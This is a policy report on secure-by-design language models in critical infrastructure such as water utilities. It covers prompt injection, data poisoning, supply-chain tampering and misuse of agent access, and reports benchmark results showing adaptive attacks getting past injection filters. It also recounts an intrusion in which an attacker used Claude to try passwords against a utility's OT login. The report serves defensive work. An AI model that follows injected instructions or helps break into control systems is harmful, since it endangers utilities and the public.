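# Regulatory Incentives and Industry Collaboration for Secure-by-Design Language Models in Critical Infrastructure

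## Language models in essential services and how they can be attacked

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have built these models into products for nearly every industry, including power, clean water and hospital care. These products have weaknesses that ordinary software does not. For example, an attacker can sometimes steer one by planting instructions in a document it will read. "Secure by design" is the principle that a product's maker treats security as a requirement from the first design decision and takes responsibility for it, instead of leaving the customer to add it later. Governments can encourage this with regulatory incentives, which are benefits or penalties tied to a company's security choices. Whether they should depends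 first on what the models do in these services and what an attack on one would look like.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, a provision from 2001, defines critical infrastructure by the consequences of its loss. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities instead covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. A service is essential if vital societal functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment depend on it. In practice, both definitions cover power, water, transport, health and finance.

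Deciding which facilities count as critical infrastructure is difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, with petting zoos and water parks listed alongside nuclear plants. A later priority list had 1,404 assets in May 2021. EU member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their own critical entities. The United States now divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Private companies own much of it, so federal plans often depend on whether those companies are willing to invest.

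### Office systems and operational technology

A utility runs two kinds of computer system. Its office IT handles email, billing and work orders. Its operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers, so an OT failure can hurt people, not just delay bills as an office IT failure would.

Engineers commonly describe the two with the Purdue model, a set of levels running from the machinery up to the head office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, used it in joint guidance to show where AI tends to be used. The water-utility examples below are illustrations.

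| Level | What sits there | In a water utility | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, valve | Source of data for models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Controller that switches a pump | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Control-room screen for a treatment line | Predictive models that flag early equipment trouble |
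| 3 | Supervision of a site | Store of past sensor readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Email, purchasing, work orders | Language models and agents for office work, data analysis and threat detection |

Most AI at levels 0 to 3 therefore consists of older predictive models that learn from sensor readings and produce a number or an alert. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the plant has exported. Several steps separate a language model from a valve, but the separation is incomplete. Staff act on what they read, and equipment vendors have begun to ship devices with AI inside, some of which need an internet connection to work.

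### What the models do, and how widely

Office work in a utility or hospital is mostly text, which language models handle well. A model can answer a technician's question from thousands of pages of manuals, draft a maintenance order from a fault report, or sort a night's alarms into those that need a person now and those that can wait. Security teams can use one to search office and plant data for signs of an intruder. An agent is software in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a ticket system or a purchasing database. CISA and ASD's ACSC list decision support, routine tasks and maintenance scheduling among the uses of both models and agents. But they warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models can produce plausible falsehoods.

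Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that early adopters are putting AI applications and controllers into live operations, and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee adds that boards and investors are driving this at the expense of testing time. The article names no adopters, and Lee has a commercial interest in raising the alarm as the head of Dragos, which sells OT security. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a think tank paper, takes a similar view. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and notes that they have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since.

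It is much less clear how many operators use language models. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, reported in August 2026 on an assessment by security chiefs from defence, finance, healthcare, energy and IT. Every participant defends an enterprise that "already runs AI at production scale". Because the panel consisted entirely of adopters, it can report what goes wrong after adoption but not how common adoption is. Clinton gives neither the number of participants nor any percentages, and the panel included no one from water or transport. The term "AI" is also too broad to measure language model use, because plants have used machine learning and statistical models for many years. A survey that asks about AI in general will count a vibration monitor from 2015 along with an agent from 2026. These accounts support the claim that large enterprises in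 several critical sectors run AI at production scale, but they do not show what share of operators use AI, or language models in particular.

### Developer, integrator, operator

A working product usually involves three parties. The developer trains the language model and offers it to others. The integrator builds a product around the model and connects it to data and tools. The operator is the utility, hospital or bank that runs the essential service and uses the product. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a large utility builds its own assistant on a model it rents.

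The developer knows what went into the training data and can change the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may also see the requests, as far as the contract allows. But it usually knows little about who or what is using the model. A question about pump pressure could come from a student or from a pumping station. Many operators also depend on the same few developers, so one flaw can affect many plants.

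The integrator writes the standing instructions that accompany every request, chooses which documents the model can search, and decides which tools it can use and with what permissions. The integrator can rarely inspect the training data and can change the model only through the available settings, unless the developer publishes the model's files.

The operator knows the plant well enough to judge the consequences of a wrong work order. It also controls staff accounts and network connections, and can require a person to approve certain actions. But it may not know much about the product, or even that a new device contains a model. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to use contracts that require vendors to give explicit details of AI features, provide a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components), state where the model runs, and include a way to switch AI features off.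 They also want vendors to tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. Operators need such clauses because vendors do not always volunteer this information.

So no single party both knows the plant and can retrain the model. Each kind of attack targets a different part of this chain.

### Four kinds of attack

Prompt injection is the most distinctive of these attacks. An attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data, so a billing program can store a customer's letter without executing anything in it, unless a programmer has made a well-known and correctable type of mistake. A language model receives the integrator's instructions, the user's question and the document it has to summarise as one stream of text. Training makes it give some parts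 more weight than others, but does not create a hard boundary between them.

Suppose a water utility's assistant reads supplier invoices, and one contains text that a human reader would not notice, telling the assistant to change the supplier's bank details. A clerk asks for a summary, and the assistant provides it but also alters the supplier's record. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes this method of attack through emails, vendor invoices and customer tickets. The FBI advises that no tool that reads untrusted material should be able to make payments, modify records or change settings without human validation.

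Data poisoning is tampering with the data that a model learns from or looks up, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. For example, if a hospital assistant finds drug doses in an internal library, someone with editing rights could change a figure on a reference sheet, and the assistant would give the wrong dose to every nurse who asks. The assistant would be working as its makers intended, because the sheet contains a false fact rather than a hidden instruction. Staff can correct a library once they find the error, but if the bad data went into training, the developer may have to retrain the model. Plants that update their models with fresh sensor readings face this risk continually. CISA and ASD's ACSC also warn that OT data can be poisoned inadvertently.

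An attacker can also target the parts around the model and leave its behaviour unchanged. A finished product contains software libraries, connectors to other systems and an update channel, and often a model file from a public repository. For example, an intruder at a supplier could alter an update to the connector that a grid company's assistant uses to search engineering drawings, so that it also sends copies of the drawings elsewhere. The company would install the update as routine, and the assistant's answers would stay correct. Network diagrams and schematics stay useful to an adversary for years, which is why the two agencies tell operators to protect them first. Attacks through suppliers are an old problem in software, but language models add more parts to check, including a model file made up of billions of numbers that no reviewer can read line by line for hidden behaviour.

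The fourth kind of attack is misuse of an agent's legitimate access. For example, a railway might let an agent reschedule maintenance crews. An attacker who gains control of the agent, through a stolen credential or an injected instruction, could have it postpone track inspections. The scheduling system would carry out the request because it is well-formed and comes from an authorised account. The FBI reports that intruders are already hijacking service accounts and access tokens, the credentials that programs use to identify themselves to each other, because this activity blends into normal business. The report is about machine credentials in general, but agents need these credentials to operate other systems.

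Real attacks would probably combine these. Injection or poisoning lets the attacker influence the model, and the agent's permissions then determine how much damage the attacker can do. If an assistant can only display text, the attacker has to fool a person before anything happens in the plant, but an assistant with a standing connection into OT removes that step.

### Attacks on language models and attacks made with them

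In all the attacks described above, the language model is the target. Most of the official warnings in autumn 2026 were about intruders who use AI as a tool to attack ordinary computer systems. People often confuse the two, partly because "AI cyberattack" can describe either.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out the stages of a break-in. Security testers built these frameworks for authorised trial attacks, and criminals then adopted them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The NCSC attributed much of this to the availability of the frameworks, together with cheap open models and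 illegal resellers of model access. It also stressed that none of the weaknesses involved was new.

US agencies followed within days. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" of this kind at federal, state and local bodies and at critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. The FBI warned on 5 December that the campaigns had begun in October 2026 or earlier, with targets worldwide in multiple critical infrastructure sectors. It did not identify the victims or the attackers. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the warning refers to AI as "super intelligence" because a Trump administration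 executive order prescribes the term.

The best-documented case involving OT dates from December 2025 to February 2026, when an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government bodies, including a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work, including the search for a way into the utility's OT. Claude found a login page that led towards the industrial systems and tried lists of passwords against it. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems, as SecurityWeek reported. The target was conventional, and any AI the utility itself used played no part in the attack.

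These threats require different defenses. The agencies recommend the same measures against AI-assisted intruders that they have recommended for years, such as patching software promptly, exposing fewer systems to the internet and strengthening logins. A utility could take all these steps and still have an AI assistant that follows instructions in a forged invoice.

None of the incidents that these agencies and Dragos describe is a confirmed attack on a language model in an operational setting. The FBI describes a method that uses hidden prompts but cites no victim. The NCSC had judged earlier that putting AI into critical national infrastructure "almost certainly presents an increased attack surface", but that judgement is about exposure rather than the number of attacks.

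A count of zero would mean more if operators could detect incidents. Lee writes that too many of them cannot establish what happened in an OT incident, when or why, because they monitor only the office network. An injected instruction that an agent carries out under its own account would be even harder to recognise, because the log would show it as normal activity by an authorised program.

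## What secure by design requires of a system built on a language model

Secure by design is a standard for the decisions a product's makers take before release. An operator who cannot tell an injected instruction from normal activity depends on those decisions. The term's usual meaning in policy comes from CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which ten agencies from seven countries published in April and a larger group revised in October. Carahsoft's *Technology by Policy* (2024), a technology supplier's summary of the October version, defines it as building a product in a way that "reasonably protects" against malicious actors gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The word "reasonably" makes this a standard of care, so a product can meet it and still be attacked successfully.

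People also use "secure by design" loosely to mean secure defaults, security added after release, or model safety training. Suppose a water utility buys an assistant that reads maintenance emails and proposes pump settings. The assistant is secure by default if it arrives with its riskiest functions switched off and logging included in the price, so that the utility is protected without extra work or charge. The design can still be poor, for instance if turning on one useful feature gives the model access to every pump. If the integrator later sells the utility a filter that scans emails for suspicious text, that is security added after release. The filter may help, but it doesn't change the assistant's permissions. In model safety training, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests or to give the integrator's instructions priority over text in an email. This makes bad behaviour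 less likely, while secure design determines what happens when the training fails.

The three principles of the 2023 guidance are that software makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be radically transparent and accountable about weaknesses in their products, and put senior leaders in charge of both. In a note on the guidance, CISA staff quoted the US National Cybersecurity Strategy's statement that end users "bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks". CISA later based a voluntary pledge on the same ideas. For a product based on a language model, the model's developer and the integrator share the maker's role, and most of the measures described below fall to the integrator.

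### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, applies secure-by-design thinking to industrial plants. This voluntary guidance for operators sets out four principles and maps AI uses to the levels of the Purdue model.

The first is to understand AI. Operators should learn how these systems fail and settle who is responsible for what with the AI maker, the OT supplier and the integrator. They should also train staff to check AI outputs against something independent, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to keep up the manual skills that reliance on AI erodes. Operators should demand that vendors build security into their products at every stage from design to maintenance.

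Principle 2 covers whether to use AI in the plant at all. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, summarizes it as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). An operator should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. The guidance gives the example of a fictional tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying the tool, the operator writes down its criteria for success (25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs) and its security requirements, including protected data and few false alarms. Vendors should accept the contract terms described earlier, explain whether the product can run without a constant internet connection, and respect the operator's policy on the use of its data for training.

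Principle 3 covers governance and testing. Senior leaders, including the chief executive, should commit to the rules, and AI should go through the same audits and risk assessments as any other system. Operators should test a product on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems, and only then in the live plant. They also need to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to its non-AI systems. Vendors can supply proof of their own security audits and explain what their tests covered.

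Under Principle 4, operators should build in oversight and failsafes. They should list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, keep people involved in critical decisions, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. CISA and its partners prefer "push-based" designs, in which the plant network sends data out to the AI system without giving it persistent access to the network.

These four principles place nearly all their demands on vendors through customers' contracts. The 2025 guidance tells buyers to insist that makers take responsibility, whereas the 2023 guidance addressed makers directly. Relying on buyers works better for a national grid company than for a small water utility with one IT manager.

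### Why the model cannot do this job itself

The obvious remedy for prompt injection would be a model that never follows instructions in an email. Programmers have already solved a similar problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or address, and a badly written website runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the website's command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

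The same repair is unavailable here because a language model has no separate channel for the email, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's NCSC. The model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Training the model, marking the email as data and scanning it for attacks are all attempts to add a distinction between data and instructions that the technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers mitigated SQL injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

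Another difficulty, unrelated to tokens, is that the pump assistant's job is to act on requests in emails, so it cannot ignore them all. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDyn* that most instructions in outside material are harmless and often necessary, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The same words, "lower the pressure at pump 3", may be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on who sent them and why.

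Published defences have a poor record against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 of them, most with a success rate above 90%, although the designers of most had reported rates near zero. Anyone who designs a product today should therefore assume that some injections will work, even though a future kind of model might be able to keep instructions and data apart.

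### A weak design and a better one

In a weak design for the water utility, one model reads the inbox, the manuals and the live plant readings. It logs in to the control system through a shared maintenance account that can change any pump's setting. It has standing instructions to ignore suspicious requests, and each morning an engineer tells it to deal with the maintenance emails. An attacker can then change a pump's speed just by sending the utility an email with instructions that the model follows. David C suggests judging such a product by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the same tools.

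In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six product designs that achieve this, at least in part. A better pump assistant can borrow from several of them.

**Least privilege.** The assistant gets only the permissions its task requires. It needs to propose settings, not change them, so its account can only read a copy of the plant data and add items to a list of proposals. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the utility has no right to set its pumps, so a model reading that email should have no right to set them either.

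**Separating trusted from untrusted text.** The better design uses two models. A "quarantined" model without tools reads each email separately, so a malicious email cannot affect how the assistant treats the others. This model fills in a form with the pump number, the requested pressure and the work-order number. An ordinary program discards any form with an unknown pump or with words where a number should be. The second model, which never sees the emails, combines the accepted forms with plant readings and drafts the proposals.

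In a looser arrangement, "plan-then-execute", the model decides on its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Text hidden in the calendar cannot make the assistant do something else, but it can change the contents of the message. At the utility, an email could not add an action to the plan, but it would still supply the number in the proposal.

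A system that is secure by design needs fixed limits outside the model, enforced by an ordinary program that checks each setting the model proposes. Suppose the engineers allow pump 3 to run between 3.0 and 4.5 bar and to change by at most 0.2 bar an hour. The program rejects anything else, however persuasive the model's explanation, and so also catches the model's ordinary errors. It gives the same answer to the same input every time, so engineers can test it like any other safety check. Limits on single pumps do not catch a harmful combination of permitted settings, so the program also needs limits for the network as a whole.

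**Human approval.** An engineer compares the model's proposal with the original email and an independent sensor reading, then enters the change in the existing control system. This protection is weaker than it looks, because tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn. If the model writes the explanation shown to the engineer, an attacker who has steered the model can also use that explanation to argue for approval. Approval is most effective when there are few proposals and the engineer sees evidence from outside the model.

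**Logging.** The log records the email, the form, the program's decision and the name of the approving engineer. CISA and its partners want the AI to have its own identity in the log, not shared with any person or ordinary machine. This helps with part of the detection problem because an investigator can see which actions came from the assistant. David C says attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can give early warning. In this system, the warning would be a run of rejected forms from one sender.

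**Manual fallback.** If staff switch the assistant off, the pumps keep running on their existing controllers and staff read the emails themselves. This works only if they still know how to do the work by hand, which is why the 2025 guidance treats the loss of manual skills as a separate risk.

An attacker can still send a plausible email that reports a false fault and requests a permitted change. The form will be valid and the number within limits. Checking the request against open work orders makes this harder, but a good enough lie could still work, as it would have on an engineer without an assistant. The better design limits the attacker to roughly what any other dishonest correspondent could do.

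### What tests of these designs found

Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an AI agent simulated office tasks, such as paying a bill, and plants injections in the material it reads. Researchers measure how often the attack succeeds and also how many tasks the agent completes, since an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes separation furthest. The model turns the user's request into a small program before any untrusted text arrives. Other software then runs the program and controls where each piece of data can flow. Li and colleagues report that CaMeL cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to nearly zero while the agent still completed many of its tasks.

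However, those attacks were fixed in advance. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models with adaptive attacks, in which a second model rewrote each injection over six rounds with no feedback except whether the last attempt had worked. Filters that scan text for injections lost the most effectiveness. When the agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless content that the agent needed.

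Designs that restrict what the agent can do resisted attacks better. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, in 7.7% against Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls by a written policy, and in 6.4% against DRIFT, which plans the permitted actions in advance. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT reduced it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE also did well and reduced completion by at most 7 points, but Ma is one of its inventors, so that result needs independent confirmation.

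*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests least privilege almost in isolation, using an agent confined by seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can reach). The model still received the full list of functions, but the kernel let it use only those that the task needed. On AgentDojo's banking and workplace-chat cases, again with GPT-4o-mini, injections succeeded 6–7% of the time, against 46–49% without the restriction. The researchers took the permitted functions from the benchmark's own solution to each task. An integrator won't have such solutions and will probably permit more functions.

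The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The engineer's "deal with the maintenance emails" is the second kind of request. "List the pressure changes requested for pumps 1 to 6" is much closer to the first, and an integrator can build that narrower request into the product.

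Defenses reduce an agent's usefulness more as tasks become less predictable. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks that all require it, with 560 attack cases. On these, CaMeL, DRIFT and other designs that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness. Progent also declined sharply because it is hard to write a good policy for many tools. With PIGuard or ProtectAI, agents completed almost no tasks. The first author, Hao Li, helped create both DRIFT and PIGuard, which makes their poor results more believable.

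These percentages will not carry over to a current product. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases with no defence. None of the benchmarks includes an industrial plant. The ranking of the defences is more useful than the percentages. Limits on action worked better than filters on text, and they reduced performance least where the task was narrow. A pump assistant does much the same thing every morning, so limits should reduce its performance less than a general office agent's, though this is an inference from office tasks.

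### What an auditor could check

An auditor could examine most of the differences between the two pump assistants without forming any view of the model.

| Auditor's check | Weak design | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| List every permission of the assistant's account | Shared account can change any pump | Own account reads a copy of plant data and adds proposals |
| Trace an email's text through the product | Reaches the model that holds the tools | Stops at a model without tools; only form fields go further |
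| Feed forbidden settings straight into the limit check | No check exists outside the model | Program rejects all of them |
| Slip known bad proposals into the approval queue | No queue exists | Auditor learns what share the engineers catch |
| Reconstruct one past change from the log | Log shows only the shared account | Log links the email, form, decision and engineer |
| Switch the assistant off for a shift | Staff find out what depended on it | Pumps run on existing controllers and staff follow a practised procedure |

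Two auditors should agree on the result of every check except the approval check, which produces a rate that someone has to judge. An attack test is still worth doing, preferably with skilled testers who can adapt their attacks to the product, but a pass shows only that those attacks failed. PIGuard, for example, would have passed a test made up of the fixed injections.

### Whether any such system deserves the name

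If prompt injection cannot be fully prevented, a critic can fairly object that it is misleading to call a product built on a language model secure by design. The label may also do harm, because a utility that trusts it may connect the assistant to more equipment. David C comes close to this view. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and writes that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

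The objection succeeds against any claim that a model will resist attack, but it is much weaker against a claim about what an attack can do. The statement "no email can cause this product to change a pump setting without an engineer" can be true even if every injection fools the model, because it depends on permissions and ordinary software. Engineers already treat many components this way. They expect a valve to stick eventually and design the plant so that a stuck valve does not flood it. The CISA definition requires reasonable protection, and a claim limited to consequences can meet that standard.

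The drawback is that the label can apply only to one product with one set of connections, and it lapses when the integrator adds a tool. On present evidence, a general agent with access to email, purchasing and plant systems could not qualify for it. The label covers confidentiality only if the makers limit what the assistant can send out as well as what it can change.

### Keeping models out of control loops

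A stricter policy would keep language models out of control loops altogether. In a control loop, a sensor takes a reading, a controller computes a response, and a pump or valve carries it out. The 2025 guidance does not go that far, but it warns against using language models for safety decisions and advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved, since problems can escalate before staff notice them.

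Security is one of several reasons to ban language models from controlling equipment. Engineers usually build some randomness into a model's output, so the same readings can produce different answers. The model may also respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing, and staff may be unable to reconstruct why it produced a particular setting. Conventional controllers, which utilities already own, have none of these faults.

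CISA and its partners do not recommend banning AI from the control loop. Where AI does update control logic, they recommend safety thresholds and points at which a person intervenes. A ban on "AI" would also catch the small predictive models that some controllers already run. The rule would therefore have to name language models, and vendors would dispute the boundary as they combine both kinds of model in one device. A ban could also give false comfort, because an engineer who approves forty proposals a day without reading them has effectively put the model in the loop.

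For language models, the ban on connections to controllers still looks like a sound default. It would restrict little now, because these models typically work on office networks, and an auditor can verify it by looking for a path from the model to the controllers. An operator seeking an exception could be asked to show a benefit that a conventional controller cannot provide. The rest of the better design would remain necessary, because an assistant with no connection to a pump can still mislead the person who controls it.

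### Written baselines a policy could cite

A reward or rule for secure design has to refer to a document that sets out the requirements. The most specific candidate is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British trade association techUK, the standard builds on the UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security and on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the full European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The standard binds companies only if a law or contract refers to it.

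The standard has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. Each principle has numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Several provisions match the auditor's checks for the pump assistant. Companies must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and must assess the risk. They must also log system and user actions, test the system before deployment, and create, test and maintain a recovery plan. The standard recommends using independent security testers and making it possible for people to oversee the system. If a company relies on oversight to control a risk, it must support that oversight with technical measures. A companion document covers how to assess conformance.

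ETSI assigns these duties to "Developers" and "System Operators", but it defines both terms more broadly than this report's water utility example does. An integrator that adapts a model and installs it for a customer could be both, so a policy that cites the standard would have to specify which party is responsible for each duty.

The weak pump assistant might satisfy some of the provisions. If its makers describe its function as adjusting pumps, access to every pump is a permission that the function requires. Another provision requires that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI sets no test or pass mark for it in the standard itself, and on the evidence above no model could meet it literally. The introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk, but none of the numbered provisions mentions it, and none requires a company to separate trusted from untrusted text or to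 enforce limits outside the model.

The American candidate is still a draft. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) at NIST, the US standards institute, released a preliminary version of a profile for AI and cybersecurity on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST held further working sessions in April and May 2026 and was still reviewing comments in mid-November. The profile is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, to fit the administration's term "super intelligence".

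Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the profile follows the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile recommends outcomes and priorities and refers readers to other documents for ways to achieve them. That suits a company planning its own security programme, but it would give an auditor less to check against than ETSI's standard, because two companies could pursue the same outcome by very different means and both claim success. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) also published a more technical draft, which classifies attacks on AI agents and the measures against them, with comments open until 18 December. It could give auditors a common vocabulary, though not a baseline.

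A policy that needs a text to build on today would therefore have to start with ETSI's. For power or water, it would also need a supplement, because CISA and its partners find that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. Their own guidance covers much of what is missing, including one-way data flows, thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and human control of critical actions. But they wrote it as advice, so someone would have to turn words like "prefer" and "encourage" into requirements that a utility can either meet or fail.

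## Why companies may spend too little on security

Unless a law or contract requires companies to follow a written baseline such as ETSI's, each company decides how much of it to follow and how much to spend. The case for regulatory incentives assumes that companies deciding alone will invest less in security than society needs. Even a company that weighs its own costs and risks correctly can spend too little, because much of the benefit of further spending would go to others.

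### Losses that fall on other people

If a cyberattack shuts down a grid company, the company loses revenue and pays for repairs. The hospitals, shops and rail passengers that depend on it may lose many times as much, and the company owes them little unless liability law requires it to compensate them. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The Council of Economic Advisers (2018), in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, warned that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in security by private companies. The council, which advises the White House, expected especially large spillovers from critical infrastructure.

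Developers can also pass the costs of weak security on to operators. The integrator of the weak pump assistant saves money by reusing a shared maintenance account, but the utility and its customers bear the consequences. Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, argue that the software industry's incentives reward speed to market, which leaves the burden of staying safe with those "least able to carry it". They led CISA's Secure by Design initiative and now run a non-profit that campaigns to change those incentives, so theirs is an informed advocate's view. A contract could make the integrator cover the loss, but only if the utility has the bargaining power to get such a clause and the integrator has the money to pay.

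Industry makes a similar argument. Clinton writes that market forces alone will not produce the security the national interest requires, partly because the benefits go to parties other than the company that invests, and partly because much of the threat comes from better-funded states and groups tied to them. The second is a different problem, since a small utility that bore all the damage from an attack still could not match a foreign intelligence service. Clinton concludes that government should offer incentives and legal certainty rather than rely mainly on mandates, an approach that would suit the companies the Internet Security Alliance represents.

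### Buyers who cannot judge security

Even an operator that bears the whole loss can choose the safer product only if it can tell which one that is. The two pump assistants look much alike in a sales demonstration, and the less secure one may even look better because it acts on emails that the other would reject. A buyer would notice in the first week that the restricted assistant completes fewer tasks, but might never notice the attacks that its design prevented. If customers will not pay more for security they cannot see, an integrator that invests in it has higher costs but cannot charge more.

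Hospitals are in this position. John Riggi, who advises the American Hospital Association on cybersecurity, said that other companies' technology accounts for the vast majority of hospitals' cyber risk and of their spending on managing vulnerabilities. He added that buyers have grown used to products that are "insecure by default". The association's complaint fits the mechanism, though it represents the buyers and has reason to blame suppliers.

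CISA gives customers questions to ask vendors, and compares this to the campaigns that taught drivers to look at a car's safety features. The comparison fits language models less well, because attackers change tactics when a defence holds, while a crash test stays the same. The danger also depends on what each customer connects the product to, so a utility would learn little from a single rating for the model. It could run the auditor's checks on its own installation, but it would have to pay the full cost itself, and so would the next buyer.

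### Weak links in connected systems

Connections between companies can make security a worse investment for each of them. Suppose a water utility and its billing contractor have linked networks. Each has a 30% chance of suffering a direct attack that costs it $10 million, and each can remove that risk for $2.5 million. If either stays unprotected, there is also a 20% chance that an intruder will pass through it to the other and cause the same $10 million loss.

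If the contractor is protected, the utility's spending cuts its own risk from 30% to zero. That is worth $3 million, more than the $2.5 million cost, so the utility pays. If the contractor is unprotected, the same spending cuts the utility's risk only from 44% to 20%, which is worth $2.4 million, so the utility doesn't pay. The contractor reasons the same way. Both can therefore end up unprotected, with an expected loss of $4.4 million each, although each would be better off if both paid. A rule requiring both to pay would prevent this, and a promise that each could trust might too.

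Language models add links of this kind, because even an assistant with strict permissions can pass on a false figure from a hacked supplier.

Security spending can also harm other companies, much as a burglar alarm may send the burglar next door. CISA reviewed the vulnerabilities of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals who scan the internet for known flaws, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026). They can move on to an easier target, so part of what one company spends only shifts the attack to another, and companies as a group could even spend too much on such defences. Better product design is less likely to cause this problem because every customer receives it.

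### Many operators relying on a few models

Suppose ten hospitals in a region each use an assistant to sort emergency cases, and each assistant has a 5% chance of being down on a given day. If the assistants run on unrelated models, the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion. If they share a model and the failures come from flaws in it, the chance is 5%. A hospital whose assistant is down can send patients to its neighbours, unless their assistants are down too. But each hospital expects the same number of outages either way, so it has little reason to pay more for a supplier whose model its neighbours don't use.

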